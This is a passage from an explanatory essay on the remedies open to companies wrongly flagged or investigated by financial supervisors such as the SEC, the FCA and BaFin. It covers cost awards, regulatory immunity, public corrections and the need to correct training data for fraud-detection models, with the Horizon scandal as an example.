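An appeal can overturn a finding, but it comes late, and a company has few ways to stop an investigation. It can refuse to comply with an SEC subpoena, which forces the agency to ask a court to enforce it, but courts usually do. In the UK, it can ask a judge to review whether the FCA acted lawfully, but that review doesn't decide whether the FCA's suspicion was right.

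A company that wins its case doesn't normally recover what it spent on it. The Upper Tribunal can order the FCA to pay a company's costs if the FCA's decision was unreasonable, but a decision can be wrong without being unreasonable. In the US, a party that defeats the government can claim legal fees if the government's position was not substantially justified, but companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees, which include nearly every listed company, generally can't.

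Courts offer stronger remedies when officials commit misconduct. In 2024 a federal judge in Utah ordered the SEC to pay about $1.8 million in legal fees and other costs in its case against DEBT Box, a cryptocurrency company. He found that the agency's lawyers had misled the court to get the company's assets frozen. Relying in good faith on a tool's mistaken output would not justify an order on those grounds.

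A company can also complain to the FCA, and then to the independent commissioner, about delay or careless handling. The commissioner can't force the FCA to pay, but can criticise it publicly and recommend an apology. The scheme is cheap to use, and an apology with reasons may matter more to Fennick's bank than a few thousand pounds.

Claims for damages mostly fail because supervisors have legal immunity. In the US, the government is also immune from libel claims, so Fennick couldn't sue over a mistaken press release. In Germany, BaFin acts only in the public interest by law, and in January 2024 the country's highest civil court rejected a Wirecard investor's claim for compensation for BaFin's failures.

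The German case helps explain why such immunity exists. Without it, investors could sue a supervisor for acting too late and companies could sue it for acting too early, so its officials might time their decisions to avoid lawsuits. Regulated firms would also have to pay any damages awarded against the FCA, because they fund it.

The drawback is that a supervisor saves no money by checking its flags more carefully. A modest fixed payment to companies could change that without opening the courts to every dispute. Suppose analysts close 80% of the 248 wrong flags, leaving about 50 honest companies that receive a letter. Paying each of them $50,000 towards its costs would take $2.5 million, a tenth of the $25 million the inquiries would cost them at the earlier figure of $500,000 each. But the supervisor could not tell which companies were innocent among those whose cases it closed, so it would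 pay some guilty ones too.

### What a correction can repair

A company that gets no compensation may still want a public statement that it did nothing wrong, but this is hard to get. When the SEC closes an investigation, it may send a letter saying that staff do not intend to recommend charges, with a warning that this doesn't clear the company. If the FCA drops a case after issuing a warning notice, it must tell the company, and it can publish the news if the company agrees. A supervisor that has named a company should announce the closure as prominently as it announced the investigation, and say whether it found an innocent explanation or just too little evidence.

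A clear statement could reassure Fennick's customers and lower the interest rate on its next loan. It would not help shareholders who sold after the first news, or bring back a chief financial officer who had left.

The Horizon cases show how little compensation can do when it is paid many years late. The 555 claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took most of it, leaving an average of about £20,000 each. Government schemes later added far more, and the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts the total at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, or about £132,000 each. Even so, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial claims process. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year (*Ministers must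 clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, Morning Star, 2026).

Some corrections come too late for the accused. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. In March 2026, the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The woman convicted had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

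A correction also has to reach the data used to train the software. Models learn from lists of past enforcement cases, and researchers and vendors keep their own copies of those lists. If a court overturns a finding against Fennick but the training data still labels its accounts "fraud", the next model may flag Fennick again, along with honest companies with similar accounts.
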